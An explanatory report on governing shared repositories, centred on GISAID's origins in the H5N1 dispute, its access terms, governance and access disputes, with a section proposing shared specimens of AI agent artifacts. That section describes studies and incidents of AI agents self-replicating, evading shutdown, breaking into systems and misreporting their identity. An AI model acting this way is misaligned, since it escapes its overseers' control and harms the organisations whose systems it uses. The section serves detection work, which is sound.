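# Governing Shared Repositories of Viral Sequences, Malware Samples and AI Agent Artifacts

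## What is a shared specimen repository, and what must its rules decide?

A shared specimen repository is a store where many parties deposit copies of things they have observed and many parties retrieve them. Two large ones serve quite different fields. Laboratories deposit virus genomes in GISAID (the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data), which opened in 2008 as an influenza database and later became the main place to share sequences of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. By January 2023 it held 14.4 million SARS-CoV-2 sequences. Companies and individuals upload suspicious files to VirusTotal, a website that scans each file with many antivirus programs.

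Each repository has rules on who may put material in, who may take it out and who can lose access. These rules affect what the repository receives, because most contributors could keep their material to themselves. Anyone who wanted to pool AI agent artifacts, a newer kind of material, would face the same problem. These artifacts are the programs, instructions and model files that AI agents leave behind when they run where nobody authorized them to.

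### A specimen and a report about it

A report is someone's account of what they observed, while a specimen is the thing they observed or a faithful copy of it. If a hospital announces that several patients have caught an unusual variant of a known virus, the announcement is a report. The specimen is the variant's sequence, its genetic text, which a laboratory reads from a swab and saves as a file. The SARS-CoV-2 sequence is about 30,000 letters long.

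Sharing a sequence lets other people compare it with their own, which an announcement alone does not allow. When South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases uploaded the sequence of the variant now called Omicron to GISAID, it learned that Botswana and Hong Kong had reported cases with the same sequence. If all three had only announced "an unusual variant", they could have been describing three different viruses.

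They can also trace descent. A virus picks up small copying errors as it spreads, and its descendants inherit them, so two sequences with the same rare errors probably share a recent ancestor. With enough sequences, a biologist can draw a family tree and estimate when an outbreak began. Biologists can use a sequence from March to answer a question nobody thought of until October, such as whether a mutation that defeats a new drug was already circulating. A written report is less useful for this because it contains only what its writer thought worth recording. A second laboratory may be able to tell from the sequence that a supposed new variant was really a contaminated sample, which it would be very unlikely to learn from a press release.

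Malware is similar. A company might report that ransomware came in by email and locked its file servers. The specimen is the program file. An analyst can run it on an isolated machine, read its instructions, find the address from which it receives commands, and notice that some of its code also appears in a file from a different victim two years earlier. The analyst can do all this even if the company is wrong about the email.

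Security analysts usually refer to a file by its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Two companies can compare hashes to see whether the same file hit them both, without showing each other the file. But a hash identifies only exact copies. If an attacker changes a single character of the program, its hash changes completely. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash either, so a hash is a poor substitute for the specimen.

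Specimens need metadata, the facts stored with them about who collected them, where and when. A virus sequence with no date or place is of little use for following an outbreak. Contributors are often least willing to share the metadata, because it can reveal which country has an epidemic or which company has been hacked.

### Contributors, users and custodians

The contributors who deposit specimens have different concerns. A university laboratory that sequences viruses wants credit, and fears that a better-equipped group will download its data and publish first. A health ministry may worry instead that a drug company will patent a vaccine based on its country's samples and sell it at a price the country can't afford. A security company uses malware files to build its product, and a rival that gets them free can sell the same protection. The victim of a computer break-in mostly wants to get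 help and avoid publicity.

Users read or download specimens, whether or not they also contribute any. They want quick access to the whole collection and the freedom to publish what they find. They worry about losing access halfway through a project, or about terms so vague that they cannot tell what could get their account closed.

The custodian, the body that runs the repository and enforces its rules, stands between the two. It needs continued contributions and funding for its computers. It also has reasons of its own to restrict copying, because it has little power over anyone if the repository's whole contents are available elsewhere. Its reasons can be legitimate, such as keeping a promise to protect a contributor, or self-interested, and outsiders often have trouble telling which.

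One organization can hold more than one of these roles. A national laboratory may contribute sequences and download other contributors' sequences, and a custodian may sell products based on what it stores.

### Why people hold back

Everyone who can use a deposited specimen benefits from it, but only the contributor bears the harm of depositing it. Let *c* be that harm, from lost priority, lost revenue or exposure, and let *b* be the benefit to each of *n* parties, including the contributor. The group gains if *nb* is greater than *c*, but the contributor gains only if *b* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 10, *b* is 1 and *n* is 100, a deposit leaves the group 90 better off and the contributor 9 worse off. A contributor acting only in its own interest would therefore keep the specimen, and if every contributor did the same, the repository would stay empty.

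Economists call this a public goods problem, and competition to publish complicates it for specimens. A hundred people can read the same sequence without using it up, but only one group can be first to publish on it. The risk to the contributor therefore tends to rise with the size of the audience. A contributor risks little by showing a sequence to five trusted colleagues, but could lose the chance to publish first by posting it on the open internet. A custodian who widens access therefore makes each specimen more valuable but may receive fewer specimens.

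Rules can encourage deposits by reducing what contributors risk, for instance by requiring users to give credit or by hiding a victim's name. They can also increase what contributors gain, most bluntly through a reciprocity rule, which gives access only to those who also contribute. Funders and governments can make deposit compulsory. Some contributors already benefit immediately, such as someone who uploads a suspicious file to VirusTotal to find out whether it is dangerous. How much the rules matter therefore depends on how much contributors already gain from depositing, which varies a lot between fields.

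### The four decisions

Any such repository has to settle four matters:

1. who may deposit;
2. who may see the material;
3. what users owe in return;
4. who may exclude whom, and by what procedure.

Allowing anyone to deposit brings in material quickly and from unexpected places, but some of it will be mislabelled, duplicated or, occasionally, planted deliberately. The material is cleaner if only vetted organisations may deposit, but the custodian will miss whatever turns up first at a small clinic or family business.

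A repository's rules must decide who may see its contents. The broadest option is open access, which lets anyone read and download without giving a name. GenBank, a public archive of genetic sequences, works this way. GISAID uses registered access, which requires users to identify themselves and accept terms first. A custodian may also supply a data feed, a regular bulk delivery to another service beyond what an ordinary account allows. Feeds matter because many people never use a repository directly and see only the tools that others build on it. Nextstrain, a public website that charts how viruses evolve, received regular COVID-19 updates from GISAID until October 2025, when GISAID stopped providing them.

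A repository may require as little from users as an acknowledgement in a footnote. It may also require them to offer to collaborate with the contributor, pay a fee, contribute specimens of their own, or promise not to reshare the material, which means passing it to people who have not accepted the terms.

Founders tend to think about exclusion last. A ban on resharing has little effect unless the custodian can exclude users who break it, but a researcher whose whole project depends on one database could lose a great deal if the custodian excludes them by mistake or out of spite. So it matters whether the custodian must give notice and reasons, and whether someone else hears appeals. An open archive largely avoids this problem for readers because it has no accounts to suspend. However, it also cannot hold users to any promise, and some contributors will not deposit without one.

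### AI agents and the material they leave

An AI agent takes actions as well as producing text. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control of AI from public traces, defines agents as systems that act on their environment with measurable effect, pursue goals through several planned steps and retain information from one interaction to the next. A program that runs a command, reads the error message and tries another is an agent, while a chatbot that only suggests the command is hardly one.

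Most agents have three parts that a collector could in principle obtain. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware without its developer's permission. The prompt is the written instructions the model receives, such as a description of its task and the tools it may use. The scaffold is an ordinary program that passes the model's output to those tools, stores notes as memory and gives the model its next turn, without which the model would produce text and stop.

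Hashes work on weights, prompts and scaffolds because all of them are files. Two investigators could check whether they had found the same weights by comparing 64-character hashes, without sending each other a file that might be hundreds of gigabytes.

The artifacts available to collect would depend on how the agent ran. As *Signals in the Noise* points out, an agent on someone's own computer leaves different traces from one that calls a company's model over the internet. In the second case, the weights stay on the company's machines, so an outsider might recover only the scaffold, parts of the prompt and some logs.

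### What a rogue AI population would be

A rogue AI population would consist of AI agents that keep running and copying themselves outside anyone's authorized control. METR (2024), a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, traced the idea to "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term it had introduced the year before for the abilities an agent would need to acquire resources, evade shutdown and adapt to new difficulties. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a population as self-sustaining and says it continues after its original task ends. It adds that once the agents run across many organizations' systems, no single party has the authority to shut them all down.

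To make a working copy of itself, an agent has to copy more than its weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) says an agent has self-replicated only if it deploys a complete, functional replica, including the weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-replication into four abilities in its RepliBench tests: obtaining the weights, installing itself on new computers, getting the money or computing power to run the copies, and staying on those computers while evading human control.

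A person may deliberately start the first copies of an AI agent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms, which people release on purpose, from agents that start copying themselves unprompted. This difference hardly matters at first for measuring the spread, but it matters a great deal to investigators looking for someone to arrest.

Specimens would help because a replicator's early growth looks like a series of unrelated accidents. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, expect that a replicator running on cheap household devices might double in number within days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become 32 after fifteen days and about a thousand after thirty. Midway through that month, a few dozen owners might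 have a misbehaving television box, and any who complained would do so to different companies in different countries. Their reports would not show whether the problems had a single cause, but copies of the files might. If the same altered scaffold turned up in twenty places, with later copies inheriting small changes from earlier ones, that would point to a single spreading line, and dated metadata would show whether it was growing.

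Matching weights would be weaker evidence. A replicator could carry its weights along or, as Zhou and Freeman note, download them again from a public site, and thousands of people unconnected to the replicator may have downloaded the same file. A rising count would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean more agents or just more people looking for them.

### What observers have and have not seen

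Agents have already been outside human control for short periods. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI defines "loss of control" as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fits that description for a couple of days in July 2026, but it does not amount to a population. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), a guide from October, lists breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of test environments as having happened, and full escape as still hypothetical.

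A November report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a similar distinction. Its author, Ben Hayum, calls the agents that escaped that summer "persistent", according to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian news account. He reserves "sovereign" for agents that would pursue their own survival indefinitely, which he presents as a danger to prepare for.

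Laboratory results are further along. In simplified tests, Zhou and Freeman found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate themselves from start to finish. Models small enough for cheap devices, with 30 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights) or fewer, completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. One model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman extrapolate that small models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The tests did not include defenders who notice and respond.

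Some specialists think the whole vocabulary is misleading. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that the summer's agents did what their training rewarded and that the security around them was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne calls the Hugging Face episode negligence. They may well be right about the cause, but an agent could get beyond its developer's control without having an agenda of its own. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, describes how an agent merely bending the rules to finish a job could arrange to run on a cloud company's hardware, where its developer could no longer switch it off.

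No population has been confirmed, but this is only partly reassuring because few people have looked. *Signals in the Noise* calls the traces that agents leave in computing infrastructure a largely unexplored source of evidence. One group of volunteers did look, and *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes a large group of agents on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud platform that were trying to extract data from a map service. The volunteers found no evidence that the agents were collaborating, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* adds that the agents stayed inside their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

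When the volunteers posted questions for the agents to find, some replies named Claude, Anthropic's model. The volunteers analysed the agents' writing and concluded that the agents were unlikely to be running on Claude. They thought it more plausible that the agents' instructions told them to call themselves "Claude Code", the name of Anthropic's coding software. A copy of those instructions would have shown whether this was true.

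## How do GISAID's terms work, and why were they accepted?

GISAID's terms grew out of a dispute over bird flu. By 2006, national laboratories had been sending influenza samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) for about half a century. WHO's collaborating centres, all in rich countries, compared the viruses, picked the strains that vaccines should protect against and gave those strains to manufacturers for free. Hammond, who sympathises with Indonesia, points out in *Indonesia fights to change WHO rules on flu vaccines* that no contract governed what recipients could do with the samples.

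### Why Indonesia stopped sending samples

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By early 2007 Indonesia had recorded 81 human cases and 63 deaths, more deaths than any other country, according to UN News' *Indonesia, UN reach accord on bird flu virus samples and vaccine access*. Governments elsewhere feared the virus would start spreading between people, and hurried to stockpile antiviral drugs and secure vaccines.

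*Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) recounts that Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, found money for the antiviral Tamiflu in 2005 but could not buy any because rich countries with no human cases were stockpiling it. In 2006 an Australian Broadcasting Corporation journalist told her that an Australian company was trying to develop a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO's guidelines forbade passing samples outside its network without the consent of the country they came from. Western companies later offered Indonesia the new vaccines at commercial prices, which officials thought unaffordable for a population of more than 220 million. In *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2007), one official called the mechanism for sharing samples "unfair".

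Patents made matters worse. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that WHO admitted applicants had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Hammond counts the international patent applications for influenza vaccines that named H5N1 in a claim: one before 2006, five in 2006 and eleven in 2007. Some of that increase must reflect new research on H5N1. But two of WHO's own collaborating centres, both American, also made patent claims, so Indonesia had reason to doubt that the network would look after its interests.

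Accounts disagree about when Indonesia stopped sharing. Elbe, who interviewed more than a dozen participants and drew on Supari's memoir, dates the decision to December 2006. CIDRAP's *WHO* (2007), published by the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre during the dispute, gives the same month. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), by four Indonesian scientists and officials including Supari, puts the decision in January 2007, according to CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*. The shipments probably ended in December, with the government making its refusal formal or public in the new year. In either case, the news of the vaccine came first. Devex (2008) reports that the officials say they learnt of it at the end of 2006.

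Nobody could force Indonesia to share virus samples. Fidler explains that WHO's network relied on habit rather than a treaty, and that the International Health Regulations then in force did not cover influenza. Revised regulations, in effect since June 2007, require countries to provide "public health information", but governments disagreed about whether that included samples.

Indonesia also claimed to own the viruses. It borrowed the idea from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that recognises each state's control over the genetic resources in its territory. Fidler thinks the comparison is poor, because the treaty concerns resources that people have cultivated and want to conserve, while H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it. His objection is legally sound, but it didn't get Indonesia to release the samples.

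In February 2007, Elbe writes, WHO offered Supari a laboratory upgrade and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. She refused because she saw the offer as charity and wanted a right instead. Gerhardsen reported a joint statement that month committing Indonesia to resume sharing, but in August a WHO official was still accusing the country of endangering the whole world. Indonesia shared some samples in September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007), but the underlying dispute lasted for years.

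### Closed databases and open archives

WHO kept some important H5N1 sequences in a private database at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which only 15 laboratories could open. The Italian veterinarian Ilaria Capua made this public in early 2006, according to *Indonesia agrees to hand bird flu information to new online database*, a press report on GISAID's website. She called on laboratories to deposit their sequences openly.

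Archives for that purpose already existed. GenBank, in the United States, exchanges records with the European Nucleotide Archive and the DNA Data Bank of Japan, so a sequence sent to one appears in all three. They are open access, and users need not ask the contributor before using a sequence. Scientists usually cite the data they use, but only by custom.

Many scientists did not trust the custom. GISAID says in its FAQ that they feared "being scooped", or beaten to publication. Governments had further worries. *Data, disease and diplomacy* (Elbe and Buckland-Merrett, 2017) mentions the cost of medicines and the economic damage to a country that becomes known as the source of an outbreak. Opening the Los Alamos database would have addressed Capua's complaint about secrecy but none of these concerns.

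Contributors to a public archive can protect themselves by having it withhold a sequence until a journal accepts their paper. GISAID does not allow this delay. It makes each sequence visible to all its users as soon as its curators have checked it, and relies on conditions of use to protect the contributor. This helps in an outbreak, because a sequence may be of little practical use by the time a paper has gone through review.

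GISAID also claims that contributors to public archives relinquish their rights. GISAID is a rival of those archives, and its claim seems too strong, because an archive can decline to police its users without contributors giving up their rights. GISAID calls its own databases "open access" because anyone may apply, but "registered access" is more accurate.

### Who wrote the agreement

In August 2006, 70 signatories announced a plan for sharing bird flu data in a letter to the journal *Nature*, according to CIDRAP's *Experts welcome Indonesia's vow to share H5N1 data* (2008). Turning the plan into a contract lasted from December 2006 to May 2008, when GISAID opened its influenza database, EpiFlu.

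Peter Bogner, a broadcasting executive from Time Warner, led the work. GISAID's *Database Access Agreement*, a page on the drafting, lists the other main participants, who included lawyers from private firms and US government agencies, influenza scientists from Atlanta and London, and one official each from the Indonesian and Thai health ministries. Indonesia's health ministry was therefore helping to write these sharing rules in the same months that it was refusing to follow existing ones.

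Experts in licensing media content developed GISAID's agreement, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Virus Sharing Key Against Next Flu Pandemic* (2016). A studio can let a television station show a film without selling it to the station, and can forbid the station to pass copies on. GISAID applied much the same idea to sequences.

### What contributors give and what they keep

The published version of GISAID's Database Access Agreement took effect on 16 March 2011 (GISAID, 2011). Contributors and users accept the same document, and using the database counts as agreeing to it.

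A contributor who deposits data gives GISAID and all "Authorized Users" a licence to store, copy, modify, display and otherwise use it. Authorized users are people and organisations that have accepted the agreement and continue to obey it. The licence is worldwide, free of charge and irrevocable, so a ministry cannot later withdraw permission to use a sequence it has shared. However, GISAID says that it will temporarily hide a record while the contributor corrects it, and that a contributor can recall a duplicate or contaminated sequence, though GISAID deletes nothing.

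The licence also leaves ownership unchanged and is non-exclusive, so a contributor can offer the same sequence to others, for instance through GenBank. The drafters avoided deciding who owns a virus. Under the agreement, laboratories named as the source of data have not given up their ownership rights "in cases where such rights might exist". Indonesia could read that wording as confirming its claim, and governments that rejected the claim could also sign.

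Contributors cannot add conditions of their own. They must accept that authorized users may want the data for research or to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and treatments. Contributors may stop outsiders from using the data, but must tell them that it is available through GISAID. They also may not prevent outsiders from signing up, so a country that distrusts a particular drug company cannot keep its sequences from that company if the company registers.

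### What users owe

A user's licence is also free and worldwide, but GISAID can revoke it and the user cannot transfer it. Its main conditions concern credit, collaboration and copying.

Anyone who publishes results from GISAID data must acknowledge the originating laboratory, which obtained the specimen, and, if different, the submitting laboratory, which produced and uploaded the sequence. In many countries a hospital collects the swab and a better-equipped institute sequences the virus, so without this rule the hospital might not be mentioned.

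Users must also make "best efforts to collaborate" with the originating laboratory and involve it in their analyses and further research. The clause does not mention the submitting laboratory.

GISAID users may distribute data only to other authorized users. They also may not use it in connection with any other database of influenza gene sequences, which includes giving others access through a separate portal or across a network of institutions, unless GISAID has authorized the operator. This second restriction goes well beyond what contributors need to get credit, and it also protects GISAID from competitors that might otherwise build a more convenient service on the same data.

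Users may not impose terms that limit what others can do with the data. GISAID explains in its summary for new users that they may not include any part of a sequence from its databases in a patent application. The clause itself does not mention patents, and it is unclear whether the clause would stop a company from patenting, say, a method of making a vaccine if the application did not contain the sequence.

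The agreement does not entitle the country that supplied the virus to vaccines or money, although Indonesia had stopped sharing largely to get vaccines. GISAID has still described its terms as a "benefit sharing mechanism" in a paper for the Convention on Biological Diversity. The benefits are credit, a chance of joint research and access to everyone else's sequences.

### How GISAID can exclude someone

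GISAID may suspend access to all or part of the database without prior notice and without liability, subject to applicable law. It may end the agreement for any reason, or none, on 30 days' notice. A breach of any term ends a user's rights automatically, without written notice. The user must then stop using all GISAID data except the data they contributed.

GISAID keeps its rights to deposited sequences after a user's access ends. If it expels a laboratory that has deposited a thousand sequences, the laboratory keeps those sequences but loses access to everyone else's, while GISAID and the remaining users keep the whole collection.

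The agreement contains no internal appeal. Disputes involving a user go to arbitration in Germany, in English, under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. The arbitrators must apply German law, but they must also decide by the agreement and otherwise by what is fair, "without regard to the laws of any specific jurisdiction". It is hard to see how they could do both. Disputes involving a contributor fall under the contributor's local law, a concession to countries that did not want foreign law to govern what happened to their viruses. A dispute between a contributor and a user would fall under both clauses, and the agreement does not specify which prevails.

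GISAID may also change the terms. It can give notice by publishing the new version on its website, and anyone who then keeps using the database has accepted it. GISAID waives a term only in a signed document, so a user cannot treat GISAID's years of tolerance as permission.

The contract would let GISAID use these powers more harshly than it says it does. GISAID says that suspensions are rare, and that its systems may block an account for 72 hours if they detect a program that copies records in bulk and slows the service for others. If data from an account turns up outside GISAID, it says it suspends the account first, then emails the user to explain why and ask for a correction. It says users can also lose access if they don't answer its compliance team.

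### Pathogens other than influenza

The published agreement refers only to influenza. It defines "Data" as information about influenza viruses, and its ban on using Data with other databases covers those "related to influenza gene sequences". Read literally, it would not govern coronavirus sequences.

GISAID also applies its terms to pathogens other than influenza. Its page on how the terms were drafted now refers to "priority pathogens", and its summary for new users covers any "GISAID Database". Registration no longer gives users direct access to the influenza data. According to GISAID's *Get Help with an Issue*, users in good standing have to request access to EpiFlu separately.

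Two letters that GISAID has published suggest how broadly it reads the clauses. In *Individual Two redacted correspondence* (2026), GISAID tells the operator of a web application that registering in January 2020 meant accepting section 2(b), the ban on use with other databases. It demands that the operator delete the GISAID data and remove everything based on it. In *Individual One redacted correspondence* (2026), GISAID recalls refusing to let a university laboratory store GISAID data in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system for approved researchers.

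GISAID could argue that people who register today know which databases they are joining, and that its right to amend the terms by notice covers any gap. A user could reply that a four-point summary on a registration page does not amend a contract. GISAID could remove the doubt by replacing "influenza" throughout the agreement and republishing it.

### One sequence, a paper and a website

Suppose a hospital in Luang Prabang takes a swab from a patient with bird flu. The national laboratory of Laos sequences the virus and uploads the result to GISAID. A university team in Toronto wants to write a paper about it and build a public website that tracks the virus's spread.

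Each team member first needs an account. They can then download the sequence, compare it with other sequences and share it among themselves, but they may not email it to a colleague who hasn't registered.

They do not need permission from Laos to publish, but they must credit both the hospital and the national laboratory. In its guide for authors, GISAID also asks for a standard sentence of thanks and an identifier, the EPI_SET ID, which points to a list of every record in the analysis. The duty to give credit covers both preprints and journal articles, whether free or paywalled. The paper may list the record numbers but may not print the sequence, so readers will also need an account to check the results.

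The team must also try to involve the hospital. An email offering its doctors a part in the analysis would be a sensible start, but the agreement does not specify how long to wait for an answer, whether the offer must include authorship or what happens if the doctors decline. The national laboratory, which did the sequencing, has no claim to collaboration under the clause's wording unless it also obtained the specimen.

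If the national laboratory has its own paper under review, a GISAID spokesperson's remarks to Science Chronicle (2025) suggest that the team should wait before publishing. The spokesperson said a meaningful effort to collaborate means not rushing to publish on someone's data while knowing that they have a manuscript under review. This is a reasonable courtesy, and it addresses the fear that kept many scientists from sharing. But the agreement contains no such rule, so a team that read only the contract would not know about it.

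The website is a harder case. The terms clearly forbid offering the sequence for download to anonymous visitors. They very likely also forbid showing a family tree of viruses with a date and place beside each one, because the definition of "Data" includes metadata. It is less clear whether they forbid a chart showing only the number of cases of each variant per week, because "Data" also includes "derivatives" of the database's contents, and the drafters did not explain whether a weekly total is a derivative.

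In practice the team would ask GISAID for permission. According to GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints* (2026), people who wanted to run public dashboards during the COVID-19 pandemic asked for extra permissions and a data feed, and made an agreement with GISAID to get them. The website would then last only as long as GISAID allowed it, as Nextstrain found in 2025.

Laos could spare the team this trouble by also depositing the sequence in GenBank. The team could use that copy however it liked, because GISAID's restrictions are contractual and bind only people who download from GISAID. A tracking site needs many sequences, though, and the team would still need GISAID for any that other countries had deposited only there.

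A vaccine manufacturer could register with GISAID and use the same sequence to design a product. It would have to credit both laboratories in anything it published and try to collaborate with the hospital, but it would not owe Laos any doses or royalties.

### Why contributors signed

In May 2008, Supari announced that Indonesia would immediately begin sharing H5N1 sequences with the new database. She had not obtained the right to vaccines she had demanded from WHO. But she had also wanted a written agreement that recognised Indonesia's interest in its viruses, and GISAID's terms came close to that.

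A standard contract most helps those who could not negotiate their own. A provincial hospital in Indonesia cannot have lawyers draw up terms for each recipient of its data, as a large American laboratory can, and if it tried, a foreign university could look for data elsewhere. Under GISAID's terms, the hospital gets the same promise of credit from every user without asking, and a third party has an interest in enforcing it. GISAID may also tell users each other's names and employers, whereas a contributor to GenBank learns nothing about the people who download from it.

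Indonesia also gave up less by sharing sequences than by sharing samples, which made the terms easier to accept. CIDRAP reported at the time that experts who welcomed the announcement were concerned that it did not cover the viruses themselves. Elbe describes the samples as Indonesia's "bargaining chip", and the country could publish sequences without giving that up entirely. Holding back samples was becoming less of an advantage, though, because companies could increasingly build influenza genes from published sequences without receiving a sample, as Hammond explains.

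GISAID's protective terms look less decisive because Indonesia had earlier been willing to share sequences without them. In 2006, before GISAID's database existed, it promised to put its H5N1 data into GenBank, according to CIDRAP's *Indonesia, FAO, OIE pledge to publish H5N1 data*. The terms may have mattered more for getting Indonesia to continue sharing, since a minister who had accused WHO of exploiting her country could defend a contract at home more easily than an archive with anonymous users.

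The duties that attracted contributors vary widely in how clearly they bind anyone. A journal editor can check within minutes whether a paper names the right laboratories, and it is easy to establish whether a file of sequences is on a public server. It is much harder to judge whether someone has made "best efforts to collaborate". GISAID tells new users to collaborate "where appropriate", which sounds weaker, while its spokesperson's remarks about scooping imply a stronger duty.

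The vagueness is of some use, because no precise rule could cover both a student who analyses one sequence from a neighbouring hospital and a group that analyses nine million from around the world and could hardly write to every clinic. But the contract also ends a user's rights automatically on any breach. A scientist who makes too little effort, by a standard GISAID has never defined, may therefore lose the right to use the data before anyone complains.

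## Who controls GISAID, and what have the disputes been about?

GISAID's vague terms give it wide discretion to decide whether a user has tried hard enough to collaborate, whether someone has broken the contract and how quickly to act. It therefore matters who makes these decisions and whether anyone can overrule them.

### The association in Munich

GISAID's legal body is Freunde von GISAID e.V. ("Friends of GISAID"), a nonprofit association registered with the Munich district court. It took over in 2013, when GISAID dissolved an earlier foundation in Washington. According to GISAID's *Governance & Expertise*, a second, US-based nonprofit provides administrative support.

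Peter Bogner, who led the drafting of the access agreement, is the association's president. In 2023 the other two board members were German lawyers who took no part in daily operations. Under German law an association's members normally elect its board, but GISAID's governance page lists its advisers and not the association's members. Opening a database account does not make anyone a member, so laboratories do not get a vote by supplying sequences.

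GISAID's original design, as Elbe and Buckland-Merrett describe it, had three independent bodies: a board of trustees to protect GISAID from political and commercial interests, a council of scientists, and a technical group for the database. The council and the technical group still exist, but GISAID's governance page no longer lists any trustees.

When GISAID's compliance staff end a user's agreement, they write on behalf of the association, and Bogner signed the association's contract with the German government. GISAID nevertheless calls its structure "horizontal". In a statement of 13 April 2023, it described the association as a "network facilitator" and put its team at more than 50 professionals in 18 countries, many of them working inside public health or research organisations. The daily work may well be done that way.

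### The agreement with Germany

Germany hosted the database from 2010 and began checking the plausibility of new records in 2011. Bogner and the federal agriculture ministry signed GISAID's cooperation contract, the *Kooperationsvertrag* (2017), in January of that year. Under it, the ministry paid for hosting, maintenance and integrating new software, with a limit of €100,000 a year on outside contractors. The association paid for software development and licences. The Friedrich Loeffler Institute, Germany's animal health laboratory, checked the records.

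The contract also gave the ministry some control over GISAID's money. The two sides had to agree before seeking or accepting money from sponsors, and had to avoid any appearance that outsiders were influencing the database. They would publish sponsors' names unless a sponsor objected. Either side could leave at the end of a calendar year, starting with 2018, with six months' notice. The ministry could leave at once if the association became a profit-making body.

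By 2021 the ministry no longer hosted the database or checked its records. The contract shows how either side could have ended the arrangement, and GISAID's governance page does not mention the ministry, but neither shows who left or why. GISAID lost both free hosting and an outside party that could veto sponsors.

Some funders became uneasy about GISAID's lack of transparency. In 2023 the European Commission and the Rockefeller Foundation criticised it, and an international federation of drug manufacturers declined to provide long-term funding. GISAID replied in its April statement that it met its funders' "rigorous reporting requirements", but conceded that its governance had not kept up with its growth during the pandemic. GISAID names the accountants and lawyers who oversee its finances, which is some reassurance, but contributors still cannot learn from this how much money it receives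 or from whom.

### The advisers and the Compliance Board

A committee of three scientists appoints the twelve members of the Scientific Advisory Council, many of whom run national or WHO laboratories in countries including China, Brazil, Japan and Senegal. WHO and the vaccine manufacturer Sanofi each have an observer on the council. The seven-member Database Technical Group advises GISAID's developers and runs training workshops. Both bodies bring expertise and probably help governments trust GISAID, but GISAID describes their role as advice and support.

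The Compliance Board is more like a court. Its members are Francis Gurry, a former head of the World Intellectual Property Organization; Jörg Paura, a retired partner at the law firm DLA Piper; and Agus Purwadianto, who once headed the Indonesian health ministry's research institute. GISAID says the board reviews major agreements on funding and operations, and possible misuse of data, case by case and "at its discretion".

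That last phrase means a suspended user can ask for a review but has no right to one. GISAID does not explain who appoints the board, whether its rulings bind the association, or whether it publishes them. Public listings also name Paura as a member of the association's executive board, so if they are current, he reviews the decisions of an organisation he helps to direct.

GISAID traces the board to the G20 meetings of 2022. But in May 2023 it still described a fair appeals process as a future priority, according to the South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations after Science article flags*. Users in disputes before then probably had nowhere to appeal within GISAID.

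### The split with the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics

GISAID's first major dispute was with the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics (SIB), the contractor that built its EpiFlu database. On 27 July 2009, SIB disconnected the database from GISAID's website and sent registered users to its own site.

Scientific American's *Open-Access Flu Research Web Site Is Relaunched Amid Controversy* gives both sides of the dispute. SIB's director, Ron Appel, said that GISAID had not paid in full, and that under Swiss law the default voided the contract and left SIB with the rights to the database it had built. A board member of GISAID's Washington foundation replied that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Swiss government had already paid SIB. The foundation took the matter to a federal court in Washington and to arbitration in Geneva. Public accounts of the split do not make clear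 how those proceedings ended.

GISAID quickly opened a replacement database, built by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and a German software company, with nearly 30,000 virus samples. These included the contents of the original database, which SIB also still had. For a while influenza researchers had two EpiFlu databases, although the project was meant to put everything in one place. This meant that neither side could shut researchers out by itself. Researchers had lost that protection by the time of the pandemic, when many countries deposited their coronavirus sequences mainly with GISAID.

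### Complaints about access in 2021

By March 2021 GISAID held more than 700,000 SARS-CoV-2 genomes. Angie Hinrichs, a software developer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wanted to show their mutations on a public genome browser, and in December 2020 she applied for a data feed. According to *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman 2021, in Science), she did not get the feed and lost access to two ready-made bulk files she had been using. She could still log in and download 10,000 sequences at a time, but downloading the whole collection would take at least 70 rounds. She had to open the records one by one to see most of the metadata.

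A dozen scientists complained to Wadman about an opaque application process, unexplained interruptions, angry telephone calls and threatening legal letters. Many would not give their names because they feared losing access. The print version of the article, *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (Science, 2021), adds that many of them blamed Bogner for a secretive and controlling culture.

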